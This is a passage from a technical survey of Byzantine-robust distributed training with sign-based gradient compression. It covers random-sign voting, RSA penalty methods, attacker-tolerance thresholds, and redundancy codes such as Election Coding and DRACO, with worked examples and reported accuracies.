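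Jin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, made this trade-off explicit. Federated learning, the setting in their title, is training on data that stay on users' devices, where they usually differ from user to user. In their scheme, a worker with gradient g in some coordinate sends

- +1 with probability (b+g)/(2b),
- −1 with probability (b−g)/(2b),

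where b is at least as large as the largest honest gradient in that coordinate. This is the same as adding uniform noise between −b and b before taking the sign. The average message is g/b, so the expected total of the votes is the sum of the gradients divided by b, and it has the same sign as their mean.

For −1, −1 and 10 with b = 10, the probabilities of sending +1 are 45%, 45% and 100%. The expected total is 0.8, and the vote is positive 70% of the time.

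But a correct expected total does not guarantee a correct majority. If the gradients are −4.5, −4.5 and 10, their mean is positive, but with b = 10 the vote is positive only 47% of the time. The third worker always sends +1, but a positive majority needs another +1 from at least one of the other two, who each send it with probability 27.5%. Raising b to 100 increases the probability of a positive vote to only 50.2%.

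Adding workers also helps, because the probability of a wrong vote with n honest workers is at most (1−x²)^(n/2), where x is the size of the mean gradient divided by b. For a fixed b, Jin and colleagues proved that training converges to within an error floor that shrinks as workers are added. Letting b grow as T^(1/4) removes the floor, but the convergence bound then falls as slowly as it does with Chen and colleagues' noise.

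Choosing b is also difficult in practice, because the bound on wrong votes is tightest when b equals the largest gradient among the workers, which no worker knows. Jin and colleagues tested both this ideal value and fixed ones. A fixed b can be smaller than some workers' gradients, and those workers send their true signs.

### How many attackers the random signs tolerate

Jin and colleagues consider attackers that know the true gradient and always vote against its sign. On average, the honest votes add up to Σg/b, where the sum runs over the n−f honest workers, and each attacker shifts the total by one in the wrong direction. The expected total therefore keeps the right sign only if

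f < |Σg|/b.

Suppose 31 honest workers each have the same gradient in some coordinate, and b is fixed at 1. The bound then changes as the gradient shrinks:

| Honest gradient | Σg/b | Attackers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.4 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 0.93 | 0 |

Even these numbers overstate the tolerance, because the bound concerns only the average. With a gradient of 0.4, the vote is right about 54% of the time with 12 attackers, compared with 89% with 6. Jin and colleagues' full theorem therefore adds a second condition on the probability of a wrong vote. The tolerance for the whole model is the lowest tolerance of any of its coordinates.

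Lowering b during training would help if the honest workers had identical gradients. Setting b to that shared value would make the honest votes certain, so 31 honest workers would tolerate 30 attackers. When the workers' data differ, their individual gradients do not shrink to zero along with the mean. For example, three honest workers at a stationary point might have gradients of −1, −1 and 2. Then b must be at least 2 even though the gradients sum to zero, and a single attacker can control the vote.

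The bound also implies an error floor. With f attackers, the vote starts to favour the wrong sign in a coordinate once the honest mean gradient there falls below about fb/(n−f). In the example with b = 1, three attackers would stop progress at a gradient of about 0.1. Increasing b reduces the error from unequal data but raises this floor proportionally.

In the experiments, the random signs still did much better than plain voting. Jin and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on 31 honest workers and up to four attackers, using the ideal b. Test accuracies were as follows:

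| Digits held by each worker | Method | No attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain signs | 70% | 47% |
| 2 | Random signs | 92% | 84% |
| 4 | Plain signs | 91% | 82% |
| 4 | Random signs | 93% | 92% |

When each worker held data for only one digit, plain voting failed even without attackers. With random signs, a larger b made accuracy fall faster as attackers were added, as the bound suggests.

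Jin and colleagues also tried to use sign voting's stronger tolerance early in training to protect the later stages. The server gives each worker a credit that rises when its signs agree with the result of the vote and falls when they disagree, and weights later votes by this credit. On CIFAR-10, five attackers made unweighted training diverge, while weighted training was almost as accurate as training without attackers. But those attackers reversed signs from the start. An attacker could instead vote honestly at first, earn full credit, and begin lying once the gradients were small.

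Server-side error feedback removed the floor for honest workers in theory, but it made accuracy worse in one test with three attackers. Jin, He and colleagues later combined error feedback with magnitude-aware sparsification in *Magnitude Matters* (2024).

### RSA: a bounded pull between models

Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, used signs differently. In their method, each worker trains its own model xᵢ, and the server keeps a separate model x₀. A penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute coordinate differences holds the two together. In each round,

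- worker i updates xᵢ ← xᵢ − γ(gᵢ + λ·sign(xᵢ − x₀)), where gᵢ is its own gradient,
- the server updates x₀ ← x₀ − γ(g₀ + λ·Σ sign(x₀ − xᵢ)), where g₀ is the gradient of a regularisation term.

Each worker thus pulls every coordinate of the server's model towards its own model by γλ per round, however far apart the two are. A Byzantine worker that sends enormous values pulls no harder than an honest one. Unlike in a majority vote, the size of the server's step also depends on the margin, so the step is small when the workers' signs nearly cancel.

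The penalty weight λ determines how much honest disagreement the method can take into account. In Chen and colleagues' example, with minima at 1, 2 and 10 and no regularisation term, the server's model ends at the median, 2, when λ is as small as 1, at 3 when λ = 3, and at the correct answer, the mean of 13/3, when λ is at least 17/3. Li and colleagues proved that the penalty causes no bias once λ is at least the magnitude of every coordinate of every honest worker's gradient at the optimum.

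A large λ also strengthens the attackers. Training converges at rate 1/T, but only to within a squared error of order λ²f², so Li and colleagues recommend a λ somewhat below the value that removes the bias. Their theorems set no upper limit on f, but they apply only to strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single minimum. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition.

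To test RSA on unequal data, Li and colleagues trained a linear digit classifier on 20 workers, with each pair of workers holding one digit. The Byzantine workers all sent copies of one honest worker's message. With eight Byzantine workers, four digits were missing and the best possible accuracy was about 60%. RSA came close to that, while Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median all failed. With equal data, RSA did about as well as the geometric median and took less computing time. Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.01 to 0.5 across scenarios. A real server would not know which attack to prepare for, so these results may overstate RSA's performance.

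### Compressing the penalty

The original RSA saves no bandwidth, because every worker uploads its whole model and the server takes the signs. But the workers know the server's model, so they can take the signs themselves and upload only one bit per coordinate. *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation* (2022) uses this method and adds randomness to protect the workers' data. It also gives a convergence guarantee for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks.

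C-RSA (2023), by He, Zhu and Ling, compresses the messages further. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as combining signs with random selection of coordinates. C-RSA's guarantee also covers non-convex losses and unequal data.

Other researchers have replaced the sign with a smoother limit based on the Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out, so its slope grows at first and then stays constant. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Personalized Federated Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit with a threshold that adapts during training.

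That November, Dong (2026) introduced another method based on a Huber penalty in *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*. Each worker's pull is now a vector of length at most λ. The server stores its latest estimate of every pull, and workers send only compressed corrections to these estimates. This creates a new weakness, because an attacker's corrections can accumulate. If each had length 10, the stored pull could reach length 1,000 after 100 rounds. The server therefore shortens any stored vector longer than λ to length λ, and honest workers do the same to their own copies so that they match the server's.

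For smooth, strongly convex losses, Dong proved that the expected loss converges to within λ²f²/δ₀ of the penalised optimum, where δ₀ measures the curvature of the server's regularisation term. This error floor does not depend on the compressor. Compression adds only a term that falls as (ln T)/T², faster than the rest of the error. The constant in that term scales as (1−ρ)/ρ².

Dong tested the method with linear classifiers on images of digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), using ten honest workers with unequal data and two Byzantine ones. In one version, all workers send the same blocks of coordinates. The server chooses most of the blocks by a ranking that the workers report and the rest at random, so that attackers who manipulate the ranking cannot exclude any block for good. In another version, a worker uploads only when its correction is large. The main attack, Min-Max, pushes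 against the honest mean as far as possible without moving further from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other. Average test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, Min-Max | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, shared blocks | 88.6 | 88.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| Dong, occasional uploads | 88.7 | 87.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
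| Dong, full uploads | 88.7 | 86.0 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| RSA | 88.5 | 85.8 | 78.2 | 73.7 |
| Geometric median | 88.9 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 81.3 | 65.7 | 72.4 | 63.6 |
| Compressed momentum (Byz-EF21-SGDM) | 89.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 67.8 |

Both compressed versions were more accurate under attack than full uploads. Dong cautions that the attack may not have been equally strong against every method, because each message format limits what an attacker can send. Shortening the stored vectors made no difference against the Min-Max attack, but under inner product manipulation with large messages, leaving the vectors at full length reduced accuracy on MNIST from 87% to 3%.

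The version with shared blocks reduced uploads to 12% of their full size. The server still sent the full model in every round, so total traffic fell by only about 44%. An earlier penalty method that communicates once every 20 local steps used less than a tenth of the total traffic of the version with shared blocks. Under Min-Max, the penalty method was less accurate by about three percentage points on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST.

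The theoretical floor, which is 10 with the experiment's settings (λ = 0.5, f = 2 and δ₀ = 0.1), is too loose to explain these accuracies. The combined loss of the ten honest workers was about 23 before training, and the penalised loss ended between 6 and 7. The bias also remains. Removing it on MNIST would have required a λ between about 1.0 and 1.7, depending on how the data were divided, which would have raised the floor by a factor of 4 to 11. Dong leaves non-convex losses to future work, so the guarantee does not yet cover neural networks.

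## 2020–2025: attackers who know the true gradient

Majority voting tolerates almost half the workers being hostile only if the hostile workers are blind, meaning they don't know the true gradient. A blind attacker that reverses its signs still votes correctly whenever its own noisy gradient has the wrong sign, while an attacker that knows the true gradient can vote incorrectly every time.

Suppose 100 workers vote on the sign of one gradient coordinate, 20 of them are hostile, and each honest worker is right with probability 0.55. The 80 honest workers cast 44 correct votes on average. Attackers who don't know the true gradient are each still right with probability 0.45, so they add 9 correct votes on average, and the majority vote is right about 69% of the time. Attackers who know the true gradient add no correct votes, which leaves the average at 44, short of a majority, and the vote is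 right about 7% of the time.

Adding workers in the same proportions widens the gap. With 1,000 workers, 200 of them hostile, the vote is right about 97% of the time if the attackers don't know the true gradient and less than once in 100,000 rounds if they do.

### The threshold

Since informed attackers never vote correctly, the expected share of correct votes is (1−φ)p. The vote favours the right sign if

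(1−φ)p > 1/2, which is the same as φ < 1 − 1/(2p).

The table gives this limit for several values of p, along with the signal-to-noise ratio S that produces each p when the noise is Gaussian.

| p | S | Informed attackers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 0.55 | 0.13 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 44% |

The limit reaches 50% only if honest workers always send the correct sign. At S = 0.1, p is about 0.54 and the limit is about 7%. Uniform noise lowers the limit to 5.5%, the lowest for any symmetric, single-peaked distribution at this ratio.

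In the image classifier that Bernstein and colleagues measured, every coordinate's signal-to-noise ratio eventually fell below 1.15. With Gaussian noise, a coordinate with a ratio of 1.15 tolerates at most 43% informed attackers, and coordinates with lower ratios tolerate fewer.

If all workers draw on the same data, an attacker can estimate the true gradient by using a larger minibatch, without intercepting anyone's messages. At S = 0.1, an honest worker has the right sign 54% of the time, while an attacker that processes 100 times as many examples has it 84% of the time.

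### Two proofs

In *SignSGD: Fault-Tolerance to Blind and Byzantine Adversaries*, Akoun and Meyer (2022) gave a short proof of the threshold. Let Z be the number of correct votes in a coordinate and H the number of those from honest workers.

1. Attackers cannot remove honest votes, so Z is at least H, whatever they send. The probability that Z is at most n/2 is therefore no greater than the probability that H is.
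2. Honest workers vote independently, so H follows a binomial distribution with mean (1−φ)np and variance V = (1−φ)np(1−p).
3. The vote can fail only if H falls short of its mean by at least a = n((1−φ)p − 1/2). If a is positive, which is the threshold condition, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of this to V/(V+a²).
4. Because V + a² is at least 2a√V, the probability is also at most √V/(2a), which falls as 1/√n when φ and p stay fixed.

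With 100 workers, 5 informed attackers and p = 0.6, the mean of H is 57, V is 22.8 and a is 7. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.32, and the simplified bound is 0.34. The actual probability is about 0.09.

The first step covers every possible attacker, including colluding ones that see all the honest votes before sending their own. It also identifies the worst attack in a single round, which is for every attacker to vote against the true sign. Z then equals H, the smallest value any strategy can produce. An attacker that knows the true sign therefore gains nothing in that round from seeing the other votes.

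Akoun and Meyer then follow the proof for blind attackers, again with minibatches of b = T examples and N = T² examples per worker in total. Their bound is

[average over rounds of E‖g‖₁]² ≤ (4/√N) · [‖σ‖₁/(2√2·((1−φ)p − 1/2)·√n) + √(‖L‖₁(F₀−F*))]²

They present this result as needing no assumption about the shape of the noise, but one step assumes the noise is symmetric. That step uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability of a wrong sign by 1/(2S²). The inequality gives 1/S² for deviations in both directions together, and halving it requires symmetry. For example, a gradient coordinate that is 1.25 with probability 0.8 and −0.01 with probability 0.2 has S ≈ 2. The bound is then about 13%, but the sign is wrong 20% of the time. Leaving out the halving fixes the error, and it makes the noise term larger by a factor of √2 without affecting the threshold.

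What replaces the assumption about noise is the requirement that p exceed one half. The earlier example with 50 and −1 violates it.

Mengoli and colleagues arrived at the same threshold in 2025 and do not cite the earlier proof. They define omniscience and the strongest possible damage formally, and they keep the assumption of symmetric, single-peaked noise. From it they derive

p ≥ 1/2 + S/(2√(4+S²)),

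which turns the threshold into a condition on S. At S = 0.1 it guarantees tolerance of just under 5% informed attackers.

### The dispute over an earlier bound

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sign-Based Gradient Descent With Heterogeneous Data*, had already published a more general bound as part of their work on random signs. They describe an attacker by the probability q that it votes against the true sign. On average, honest workers give the right sign a lead of (n−f)(2p−1) votes, and attackers reduce it by f(2q−1). With many workers, the limit therefore approaches

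f/(n−f) < (2p−1)/(2q−1).

For p = 0.55, the tolerated fraction depends on q as follows:

| q | Attackers tolerated |
|---|---|
| 0.55 (blind, reversing its signs) | 50% |
| 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 17% |
| 1 (always wrong) | 9% |

The 50% figure for blind attackers and the threshold for informed ones are thus the two ends of one formula.

Mengoli and colleagues object that a fixed probability describes a Byzantine worker poorly, because such a worker can do anything and may know what the defenders expect of it. They also say that the proof by Jin and colleagues doesn't define the strongest damage, doesn't account for cooperation between attackers, and relies on a constant c for which it gives no formula.

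The threshold itself still holds. Jin and colleagues treat attackers that are always wrong as the worst case, and Akoun and Meyer confirm this in their first step, at least within one round. When q = 1, attackers also have nothing left to coordinate, and Mengoli and colleagues themselves show that the two thresholds are identical.

The objection about cooperation matters when q is below 1, because the theorem treats the attackers' votes as independent. Suppose there are 320 honest workers with p = 0.6 and 80 attackers with q = 0.75, which satisfies the theorem's condition. If the attackers decide independently, the majority vote is right about 88% of the time. If all 80 follow one shared random choice, each still votes wrongly 75% of the time, but the majority vote is right only about 37% of the time.

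The constant c is a safety margin, and it is easier to check than the objection implies. The theorem requires a bound on the probability of a wrong vote of at most (1−c)/2 for some positive c, and anyone who knows n, f, p and q can calculate whether such a c exists. But the condition is strict when there are few workers. With p = 0.55 and 80 honest workers, it fails even without attackers. With 8,000 honest workers, it allows 695 attackers, while the threshold alone would allow 799. Jin and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the objection.

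### Near a stationary point

As training approaches a stationary point, the gradient shrinks but the minibatch noise generally does not, so S falls towards zero, p towards one half, and the tolerated fraction towards zero. With 100 workers and Gaussian noise, a single informed attacker can tip the vote once S is below about 0.013. Akoun and Meyer's bound does not show this because it treats p as a constant.

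The attackers still cannot wreck the model at will. Near a minimum, they can push a parameter away from its best value only until the gradient is large enough for the honest workers to win the vote again. The result is an error floor. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise for one example and each minibatch has b examples, then S = |g|√b/σ, so with many workers the floor in a coordinate is roughly

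|g| ≈ sσ/√b,

where s is the value of S at which the threshold equals the attackers' share. For a third of the workers, s is 0.67. More workers do not lower this floor if the attackers' share stays the same, so the factor 1/√n in Akoun and Meyer's noise term cannot hold all the way to a stationary point.

Larger minibatches lower the floor, but halving it takes four times as many examples. If b grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, as in the theorems, the floor falls as 1/√T, and voting can converge with any fixed fraction of informed attackers below one half. The 50% figure therefore holds provided that the workers can process minibatches that grow with the accuracy they want.

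Momentum has a similar effect at no extra computing cost. With β = 0.9 it divides the standard deviation of the noise by √19, or about 4.4, as long as the true gradient changes little over the last ten or so rounds. For Gaussian noise, the limits are:

| S for one minibatch | No momentum | Momentum, β = 0.9 | Minibatch 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | just under 50% | just under 50% |
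| 0.1 | 7% | 25% | 41% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 3% | 7% |
| 0.001 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Both methods only delay the decline. Once S is small, the number of tolerated attackers falls about tenfold when the gradient shrinks tenfold, with or without momentum.

When all workers are honest, momentum can remove the need for both huge minibatches and the assumption about the shape of the noise, according to analyses cited in *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025). *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025), also with honest workers, gives guarantees for majority voting with momentum on unequal data. Akoun and Meyer's theorem, by contrast, covers only the case without momentum.

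Momentum also creates a weakness if an attacker can move from machine to machine. A worker that recovers from an attack still has false gradients in its running average, so it keeps sending bad messages for a while. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) shows this for full gradients. In its experiment, three workers trained with momentum for 3,000 rounds, and the server took either the mean or the coordinate-wise median. When the attacker kept switching workers, training drifted to worse points, and it drifted further under a stronger attack.

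### From one round to a whole run

Voting against the true sign is the most damaging attack in a single round, but it need not be over a whole run. It increases the loss greedily, so it can get stuck at a low local maximum. Suppose the loss has a valley between a peak of 2 on the left and a peak of 10 on the right. The model starts on the valley's left slope, and the slopes are gentle enough for the attackers to control the vote. Always voting for the wrong sign pushes the model up to the left peak and holds it there, at a loss of 2. The attackers can reach 10 by letting training descend into the valley first and then pushing the model up the right side.

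Attackers may also aim for a particular bad model rather than a high loss. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that powerful attackers may steer training to a bad minimum, and their guarantee does not rule this out.

The convergence proof adds up bounds for individual rounds. Each bound holds for any messages the attackers send and any model that earlier attacks have produced, so the proof works even if the greedy attack is not the worst over a whole run. The proof requires fresh, independent minibatch noise in every round, which is one reason momentum complicates the argument. It also requires p to stay above 1/(2(1−φ)) at every model the training reaches. Attackers influence which models those are, so they can try to steer training towards regions where the honest signs are unreliable.

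The best attack depends on whether the server remembers earlier rounds. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that ten examples are too few to reveal in one round whether a worker has reversed its gradient. The difference accumulates over many rounds, and the paper's method caught all the sign-flipping workers within 150. Those workers sent full gradients, but accumulating evidence across rounds also works when workers send only signs.

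Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, have the server estimate each worker's error rate e by comparing its past signs with the results of the vote, then weight its vote by ln((1−e)/e). A worker that is wrong 45% of the time gets a weight of 0.2. If it reverses all its signs, it is wrong 55% of the time and gets a weight of −0.2, which restores the original signs. Steady sign flipping therefore helps training, and random votes, which get a weight of zero, do more harm. Park and Lee prove that the convergence rate does not depend on the number of attackers as long as honest workers are in the majority.

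But their attackers have no access to honest workers' data and reverse the signs they compute themselves. Informed attackers could make the method favor them over the honest workers, because the server measures errors against its own votes. In the opening example, with 20 informed attackers among 100 workers, an unweighted first vote is wrong 93% of the time. If every coordinate were like the one in that example, the server would estimate an error rate of about 7% for the attackers and 53% for the honest workers, and would then give the attackers a weight of about 2.6 and the honest workers a slightly negative one.

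Memory still seems necessary. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that any training method without memory diverges under attacks coordinated over time, and shows that momentum on the workers provides enough memory to defend against them.

### Experiments with informed attackers

Akoun and Meyer tested attackers that see all the honest signs and collude. When the attackers have enough votes to decide the result, they try to make the total zero, which leaves the parameter unchanged in the software used. This is milder than the attack in the proof, since the same votes could often have moved the parameter the wrong way. On MNIST, signSGD still learned with more than 30% attackers, but less well. With momentum, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary distributed training even when almost half the workers were hostile. These results show that voting withstands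 attacks that try to stop parameters from moving, but they are weaker evidence about attacks that move parameters the wrong way.

Jin and colleagues found that reversing signs damaged random-sign voting on CIFAR-10 more than sending the signs of Gaussian noise or of the "a little is enough" attack vector. This fits the single-round analysis, but the attackers computed their gradients on minibatches of 32 images, so they were closer to blind attackers than to ones who know the true gradient.

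Mengoli and colleagues came closest to testing the threshold. Their first experiment used the same kind of quadratic test as Bernstein and colleagues, also with 27 workers, but included attackers that knew the exact gradient. Because the gradient of this loss equals the parameter vector and the noise has standard deviation 1, 9 such attackers should make the parameters stall at roughly 0.67 when each worker uses one example per round and at 0.03 when it uses 500. Consistent with this prediction, convergence in the experiment depended on the minibatch size.

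They then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, again with 27 workers. The attackers could not know the exact gradient here. Each computed a gradient on its own minibatch, the attackers held a majority vote among themselves, and all of them sent the opposite of the result. If each attacker has the right sign with probability 0.6, the joint estimate of 13 attackers is right 77% of the time. The outcome depended strongly on the minibatch size:

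| Minibatch | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 500 | no convergence with more than 33% attackers |
| 256 | 200 | no convergence with 48% attackers |
| 512 | 200 | convergence with up to 48% attackers |

The threshold accounts for this pattern well. A limit of 33% corresponds to S = 0.67. Making minibatches four times larger doubles S and raises the limit to 45%, so 48% attackers should still be too many. Making them eight times larger raises S to 1.9 and the limit to 48.5%, just above the 48% that 13 attackers among 27 represent.

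The close match is partly luck, because the coordinates of a network have very different signal-to-noise ratios and each setting ran only once. The runs were also short. At a learning rate of 0.0001, no parameter could move by more than about 0.02 in 200 rounds, so the runs cover the early part of training, when gradients are large and honest workers' signs are most reliable.

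## 2020–2026: giving several workers the same data to protect compressed messages

Larger minibatches make it harder for informed attackers to control a sign vote. Giving several workers the same data can also help. Each honest worker then computes several gradients and condenses them into one message of the usual length, which agrees more often with the other honest messages. However, this requires workers to repeat one another's computations.

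The redundancy r measures this extra computation. If there are as many data partitions as workers, r is the average number of partitions a worker processes per round. Ordinary training has r = 1.

### Exact protection for full gradients

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses repetition to undo attacks completely. In the simplest version, to tolerate f Byzantine workers, every worker in a group of 2f+1 computes the same sum of gradients, and the server keeps the message that most of the group sent. Even if all f Byzantine workers are in one group, the f+1 honest members outvote them, so the trained model is identical to one trained without attackers. No scheme can guarantee this with fewer than 2f+1 copies of each gradient, so tolerating 20 attackers requires computing each gradient 41 times. With only 2f copies, f attackers could agree on a false value and tie with the honest workers.

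A server that can compute some gradients itself needs fewer copies. *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number to f+1. If the copies disagree, at least one is wrong, and the server can find out which by computing the gradient itself. This takes at most f computations by the server and some extra rounds of short messages. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (2024) proves limits on how far such a scheme can reduce copies, server work and communication.

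With fewer copies and no such checks, it matters which workers share data. Suppose 15 workers form five groups of three. An attacker that knows the groups can take over two workers in one group and corrupt 20% of the gradients. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) spreads the copies so that any two workers have little data in common. With 25 partitions assigned using Latin squares, any two of the 15 workers share at most one partition, so the same attacker can corrupt at most 4% of the gradients.

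### Election Coding with five workers

Sohn, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Election Coding for Distributed Learning*, brought repetition to sign voting. Their method, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, holds two votes in each coordinate:

1. Each worker computes the sign of the gradient on every partition it holds.
2. It takes the majority of those signs and sends the result as one bit.
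3. The server takes the majority of the workers' bits.

The server should end up with the majority of the partitions' signs, which is what an ordinary vote among honest workers would give. Suppose there are five partitions with signs −, +, −, + and +, so the right answer is +. One of the paper's allocations works as follows:

| Worker | Partitions | Signs | Bit sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | − | − |
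| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | +, −, + | + |
| 3, 4 and 5 | all five | −, +, −, +, + | + |

Four of the five bits are +, and one attacker can reduce that only to three, which is still a majority. In an ordinary vote, with one partition per worker, only three of the five bits would be + before any attack, so one attacker could reverse the result.

The allocation works for any signs. Workers 3, 4 and 5 have all five partitions, so their bits are always right if they are honest. Worker 1 is wrong only if partition 1 has the minority sign, and worker 2 only if at least two of its three partitions do. They cannot both be wrong, because that would take three minority signs out of five. At most one honest bit is therefore wrong, and the attacker can add only one more, so at least three of the five bits are right. The redundancy is (1+3+15)/5 = 3.8.

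Overlapping data alone does not give this protection. Sohn and colleagues illustrate the general scheme with another allocation, in which the five workers hold partitions {1}, {2}, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 4}. If only partitions 1 and 3 are positive, workers 1, 3 and 5 send + and outvote the other two, so the result is wrong even with no attacker. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that an example in the submitted version failed with one Byzantine worker.

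### The deterministic code

The five-worker allocation is the smallest case of a general code for an odd number of workers. Of the n workers, (n−1)/2 − f hold one partition each, a few hold overlapping blocks of 2f+1 partitions, and the rest hold every partition. For any f up to (n−3)/2, the server's result always equals the majority sign across the partitions.

Sohn and colleagues assume that attacks occur on the communication links and that the workers are honest. But their proof requires only that at most f bits are false, so it also covers hostile workers, including colluding ones that know the true gradient. Unlike the tolerance of an ordinary vote, this guarantee does not depend on the signal-to-noise ratio. It does not fix the failures that sign voting has even without attackers, such as following the median when data differ between workers.

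The redundancy is high:

| Workers | Attackers | Deterministic code | 2f+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 15 | 3 | 10.2 | 7 |
| 101 | 1 | 28.2 | 3 |
| 101 | 20 | 70.1 | 41 |

If even one of 101 workers is an attacker, 27 workers must process all the data, because the partitions' signs may split 51 to 50.

Sohn and colleagues say that the codes in *DRACO* were designed for real-valued gradients. This is an obstacle for its second code, which reconstructs the sum by solving equations, but not for its simpler code, which divides workers into groups. If all workers in a group compute the same gradient and apply the same deterministic compressor, the honest messages are identical and the server can still identify them by majority. With 15 workers and two attackers, three groups of five would give the server three reliable group signs at r = 5, while their deterministic code needs r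 = 9. The server would then take a vote among three groups instead of 15 partitions, but each group's sign would come from five times as much data.

Work on slow workers supports this distinction. *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (Ou-azzou, Kissami and Bergou, 2026) studies codes that let the server recover the full gradient when some workers don't respond in time. If the server only adds messages, compression has the same effect as in ordinary compressed training with fewer, larger partitions. If it computes, for example, ten times one message minus nine times another, it also multiplies their compression errors by ten and nine. In tests with 100 workers sending the largest 5% of coordinates, training diverged with codes that had large coefficients, while the additive code stayed within 0.022 of its uncompressed score.

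### The random code

Sohn and colleagues' other code requires less computation and is more flexible. Each worker takes each partition independently with the same probability, so the designer can choose any average r. They prove that with r of about 2√(n ln n), the tolerated fraction of attackers approaches one half as n grows, even if every attacker knows the true sign and votes against it.

For 40 workers this means r ≈ 24, so each worker processes more than half the data. Sohn and colleagues give an example with 40 workers, 20% of them Byzantine, where the vote is wrong less than 1% of the time. But the example assumes a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 for a single data point and minibatches of 128, which gives S ≈ 11. At that ratio an honest worker has the wrong sign at most 0.2% of the time, so an ordinary vote would almost never fail either. With the same workers, attackers and r, the theorem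 gives no guarantee once S falls below about 1.4. In Bernstein and colleagues' image classifier, every signal-to-noise ratio was below that level for most of training. In the accompanying convergence theorem, the gradient shrinks to zero while the minibatch size stays fixed, so S drops too low to meet the theorem's own condition before the gradient reaches zero.

The proof also treats the honest workers' bits as independent, although workers that share partitions share their errors. In an extreme case, five workers all hold the same five partitions, each of which has the right sign with probability 0.6, so they all send the same bit. That bit is right 68% of the time. If the bits were independent, the vote would be right 81% of the time.

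### Training times under attack

Sohn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with momentum while the attackers reversed their bits. The table shows how many minutes training took to reach a given test accuracy.

| Workers | Attackers | Accuracy | r = 1 | r = 2 or 2.5 | r = 3 or 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 85% | 191 | 119 | 137 |
| 5 | 1 | 89% | never | 287 | 392 |
| 9 | 2 | 89% | 382 | 334 | 351 |
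| 5 | 2 | 88% | never | 245 | 245 |
| 9 | 3 | 79% | 750 | 352 | 123 |
| 9 | 3 | 88% | never | 609 | 394 |

Sharing data saved time in every setting, even though each round took more computation. More redundancy helped only with three attackers among nine workers. In the other settings, r = 2 or 2.5 was enough, and extra copies slowed the rounds or made no difference. When Sohn and colleagues halved the minibatches, so that workers did only 1.25 to 1.5 times the usual work, sharing data still saved time, and accuracy remained 20 to 30 percentage points above that of the ordinary vote. With 15 workers, six of them attackers, this version also beat the coordinate-wise median of full gradients, which needs 32 times the bandwidth.

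These results are weak evidence about informed attackers. The attackers reversed a result they had computed from their own partitions, so their votes were sometimes right. The random code's redundancy of 2 to 3 was also far below what its theorem requires (about 9 for nine workers and 13 for 15). The deterministic code (r = 3.8) has a guarantee for one attacker among five workers, but not for the two in the fourth row.

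### Averaging shared gradients before compression

Giving workers overlapping data can also help when they send averages of gradients. In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025), each worker holds several data subsets and sends one combined gradient, and the server aggregates the workers' messages with a robust rule. As the overlap grows, the honest messages become more alike, so the error floor falls, reaching zero when every worker holds all the data.

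In March 2026, Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, added compression. Their method, Com-LAD, gives every worker a copy of the whole dataset, divided into n subsets. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. The server puts the subsets in a random order and gives each worker, also at random, a different starting point in that order.
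2. The worker computes the gradients of r consecutive subsets, continuing from the beginning when it reaches the end.
3. It averages the r gradients, applies an unbiased compressor and sends the result.
4. The server combines the messages with a robust aggregation rule.

Suppose five subsets have gradients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 in one coordinate. Their mean is 4 and their variance is 10. If each worker averages three consecutive subsets (r = 3), wrapping around at the end of the list, the workers' averages are 2, 3, 5.7, 5 and 4.3. The mean is still 4, but the variance falls to 1.8. The bound on a robust rule's squared error falls in the same proportion, which leaves attackers less influence.

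If ζ² now measures the disagreement between the subsets, the expected squared distance of a worker's average from the overall mean is at most

V = ζ²(n−r)/(r(n−1)).

Exactly r workers receive each subset, and Li, Allouah and colleagues prove that this even spread is the best possible for their bound. With 100 workers, V is 0.33ζ² at r = 3, 0.09ζ² at r = 10 and zero at r = 100.

### How much computation offsets compression

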